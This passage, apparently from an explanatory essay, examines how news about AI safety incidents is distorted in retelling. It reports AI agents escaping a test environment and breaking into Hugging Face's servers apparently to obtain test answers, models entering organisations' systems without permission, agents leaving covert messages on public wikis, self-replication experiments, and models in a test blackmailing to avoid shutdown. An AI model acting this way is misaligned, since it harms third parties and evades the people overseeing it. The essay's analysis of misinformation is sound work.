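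The exact percentages depend on another model's judgement of which version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average human rating fairly well, but individual people often disagreed with one another. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite suggests that human writers do this too, inflating about 30 per cent of the findings they report in the media.

A chatbot's paraphrase has put invented quotations into a news story about AI. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by a blogger named Shambaugh, describes an agent that published an attack on him. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted sentences he had never written. 404 Media reported that one of the article's writers said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for its actual text. Searching the blog for the quotations would have shown that they weren't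 there.

### Andrew Yang and the "polluted" internet

In a CNBC interview on 16 September 2026, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang first described a claim as the belief of an unnamed AI lab head, then stated it as fact. Comic Sands' *Andrew Yang Alleges Alarming Reason AI CEOs Actually Agreed To Slowdown* quotes him as saying, "I met with the head of a lab yesterday who has this belief". The belief was that escaped AI agents had planted self-replicating code all over the internet, and that any new agent that found it would start to copy itself. A few sentences later, Yang said, "And so now the major firms have polluted the internet." He also gave this as the reason OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down, since they would need time to build artificial internets for their models.

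Companies had confirmed several incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission, PBS reported. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used wikis as makeshift message boards, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. Nolan (2026) reported further sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

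Agents had left messages for one another on public websites. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes agents that had also written self-replicating malicious code, but in a simulated test. Yang's source may have combined reports like these, or known something outsiders did not. None of the confirmed incidents involved code that waits on forums and turns each visiting agent into a swarm. The website Gadget Review checked the claim and found no public record of such code.

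No laboratory seems to have answered Yang directly. The closest to an answer is a study Anthropic published in October on whether AI could spread from device to device by itself. In a simplified setting with some protections removed, one model spread another to all eight devices in four of five attempts. But Anthropic stressed that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*. This is evidence against swarms that already multiply unaided across the internet, but it does not rule out that agents left instructions somewhere. Anthropic also thought that self-replicating systems might arrive soon.

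Coverage in other languages added a small error. Cadena 3's *Conversaciones sobre la seguridad de la IA se vuelven virales*, from Argentina, and Habertürk's *Yapay zeka güvenliği tartışmaları kontrolsüz büyüyor*, from Turkey, both placed the interview on CNN. Both also paired it with the same podcast appearance by an OpenAI researcher, so they probably drew on the same earlier article, though a reader who saw both might take them for independent reports. Cadena 3 also cited a specialist in AI security who thought the scenario unlikely.

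The conservative site Townhall called Yang's story "wildly untrue" and made an error in the other direction, arguing that models lack the freedom, credentials or "path" they would need to run on outside systems. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers two months earlier. Townhall also cited a man who had told any AI reading his X post to copy itself, after which nothing happened. One post on one site is a poor test, because nobody knows which agents read it or what tools they had.

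General Joshua Rudd, the head of the American military's Cyber Command, spoke to Senator Mark Warner about Anthropic's latest model. The Economist then reported Warner's recollection that the model could get into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. On social media, this secondhand account of what the model could do became a claim that AI had hacked the National Security Agency. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* rejects that claim.

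### A catastrophe dated 9 June 2027

In a story that circulated widely in Thailand, AI escapes human control in 2027. On 9 June, three billion phones ring at once and display the word "goodbye". The story also includes a worldwide internet shutdown and 47 billion AIs. It is presented as based on the work of Dan Hendrycks, a well-known AI safety researcher.

MGR Online compared the story with Hendrycks's 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and found none of these events in it. The paper argues that competition among many AIs in an economy, or among companies and states to use them, may favour systems that seek power, deceive people or act selfishly. In the story, this general claim became a scene with a date and a specific number of phones.

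Anyone can already check whether Hendrycks predicted that the phones would ring, though the event itself can't be confirmed or ruled out before June 2027. His name gave the fictional Thai story the authority of research. Citrini's memo, dated 2028, was also fictional, but its preface called it a scenario and its authors signed it. MGR Online may be right that the Thai story was an attempt to explain the paper's ideas to ordinary readers, but anyone who learned about those ideas only from the story would have a false impression of what the paper contains.

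In early 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about setting up private channels, and some people took this for a plot. A commentator quoted by Reason (2026) thought the posts were closer to a science fiction story that the bots were writing together. Fortune (2026) contrasts them with an older story about Facebook bots that invented a private language. Those bots did depart from ordinary English, but only because that was the most efficient way to negotiate with each other.

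### Tests and surveys without their conditions

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in an invented scenario, and some resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. They threatened no real person. But when a retelling leaves out the words "in a test", "an AI resorted to blackmail" reads like a report of a real crime. The title of a Drew Spartz video went further by replacing "blackmail" with "murder".

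The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing that happens in a test is real. OpenAI's agents were also taking a test in July, but the servers they broke into belonged to a real company, Hugging Face. "It was only a test" is therefore a misleading reply to someone worried about the break-in, though it is a fair one to someone who thinks a chatbot blackmailed a real engineer.

Retellings can also confuse one test with another. The OECD, an international organisation, keeps a public list of AI incidents, some with summaries written by AI. Its *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) says that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic "escaped controlled environments", but only OpenAI's had broken out. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models were told they were in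 a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The OECD's account makes Anthropic's models seem better at escaping than they had shown, and leaves out the company's mistake.

A title can exaggerate or understate the same events. *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, by Shapira, links to Anthropic's first account, which has the calmer title *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. "Rampage" exaggerates three break-ins, but someone who read only "incidents" might not realise that any break-ins had happened.

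Survey results also lose their qualifications when they are retold. In 2023, Tristan Harris promoted his video *The AI Dilemma* with the line that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". The researchers surveyed had answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and disempowerment might leave everyone alive. Nirit Weiss-Blatt also pointed out, in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, that only 162 people had answered this question and 81 of them had put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

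She called the claim about half of researchers false. It was accurate for the 162 people who answered, but the sample was too small and the response rate too low to be confident about the whole field. The later, larger survey found medians of 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. By that measure, "half say at least 10 per cent" was about right for one wording and too high for another, and "everyone dies" was wrong for all of them.

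### A real break-in called a "tale"

OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Six days later, Wilkins (2026) cast doubt on this account in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*. The article's summary begins, "Holes are beginning to form in OpenAI's story". Someone who saw only the headline could conclude that OpenAI had made up the incident.

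Some suspicion was reasonable, because a company that sells AI can benefit from stories about how capable its models are. But the next day, Politico reported an analysis by Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. According to the article, as quoted in the forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, the agents had spent "more than four days loose on the internet", and a second AI company confirmed that they had also targeted one of its customers. The details missing from OpenAI's account made the event more serious.

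By 1 September, OpenAI had reported enough detail about the attack for Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, to urge all companies to rethink how they secure AI agents. The company was less open about the wikis. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accuses it of keeping quiet until outside researchers published the story and then trying to downplay it. Mowshowitz accepts that the episode revealed no new abilities, but it did show that agents with harmless search tasks could start to behave this way.

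### Which changes a reader can catch

These retellings contain five kinds of change, and opening the source helps more with some than with others.

| Change | Example | What a reader can learn from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions removed | Blackmail in an invented scenario | That it was a test, which settles the matter |
| Fiction read as fact | The 2027 catastrophe | That Hendrycks's paper contains none of it |
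| Separate events merged | OpenAI's and Anthropic's "escapes" | The difference, but only by reading both companies' reports |
| Hearsay given authority | Yang's self-replicating code | That it was one unnamed person's belief, but not whether it was true |
| Real event dismissed | The "tale" about Hugging Face | What the company admitted, but not whether its account was complete |

The first two are the easiest to catch. Reading Coxon's post was enough to show that one outlet had dropped the "not" from his sentence about OpenAI. Checking takes longer when the source is an academic paper. It fails if the reader stops at a summary that omits a condition stated in the full text, as the summary of the MIT report on failed AI projects did.

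Dismissals are harder to check, because the first source is often a company with reasons to exaggerate or play things down. A second account from someone with different interests is more useful than a closer reading of the first. Hugging Face, for example, had no obvious reason to invent an intrusion into its own servers.

Hearsay is the hardest to verify because the person who could confirm it is unnamed. Evidence for Yang's claim would have to come from the laboratories, and their silence is hard to interpret. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI's executives knew about one wiki incident for weeks before Reuters reported it. The company later said that it needed to disclose more. Because companies don't always report such incidents promptly, the absence of self-replicating code from the public record is weaker evidence against Yang's claim than it would otherwise be.
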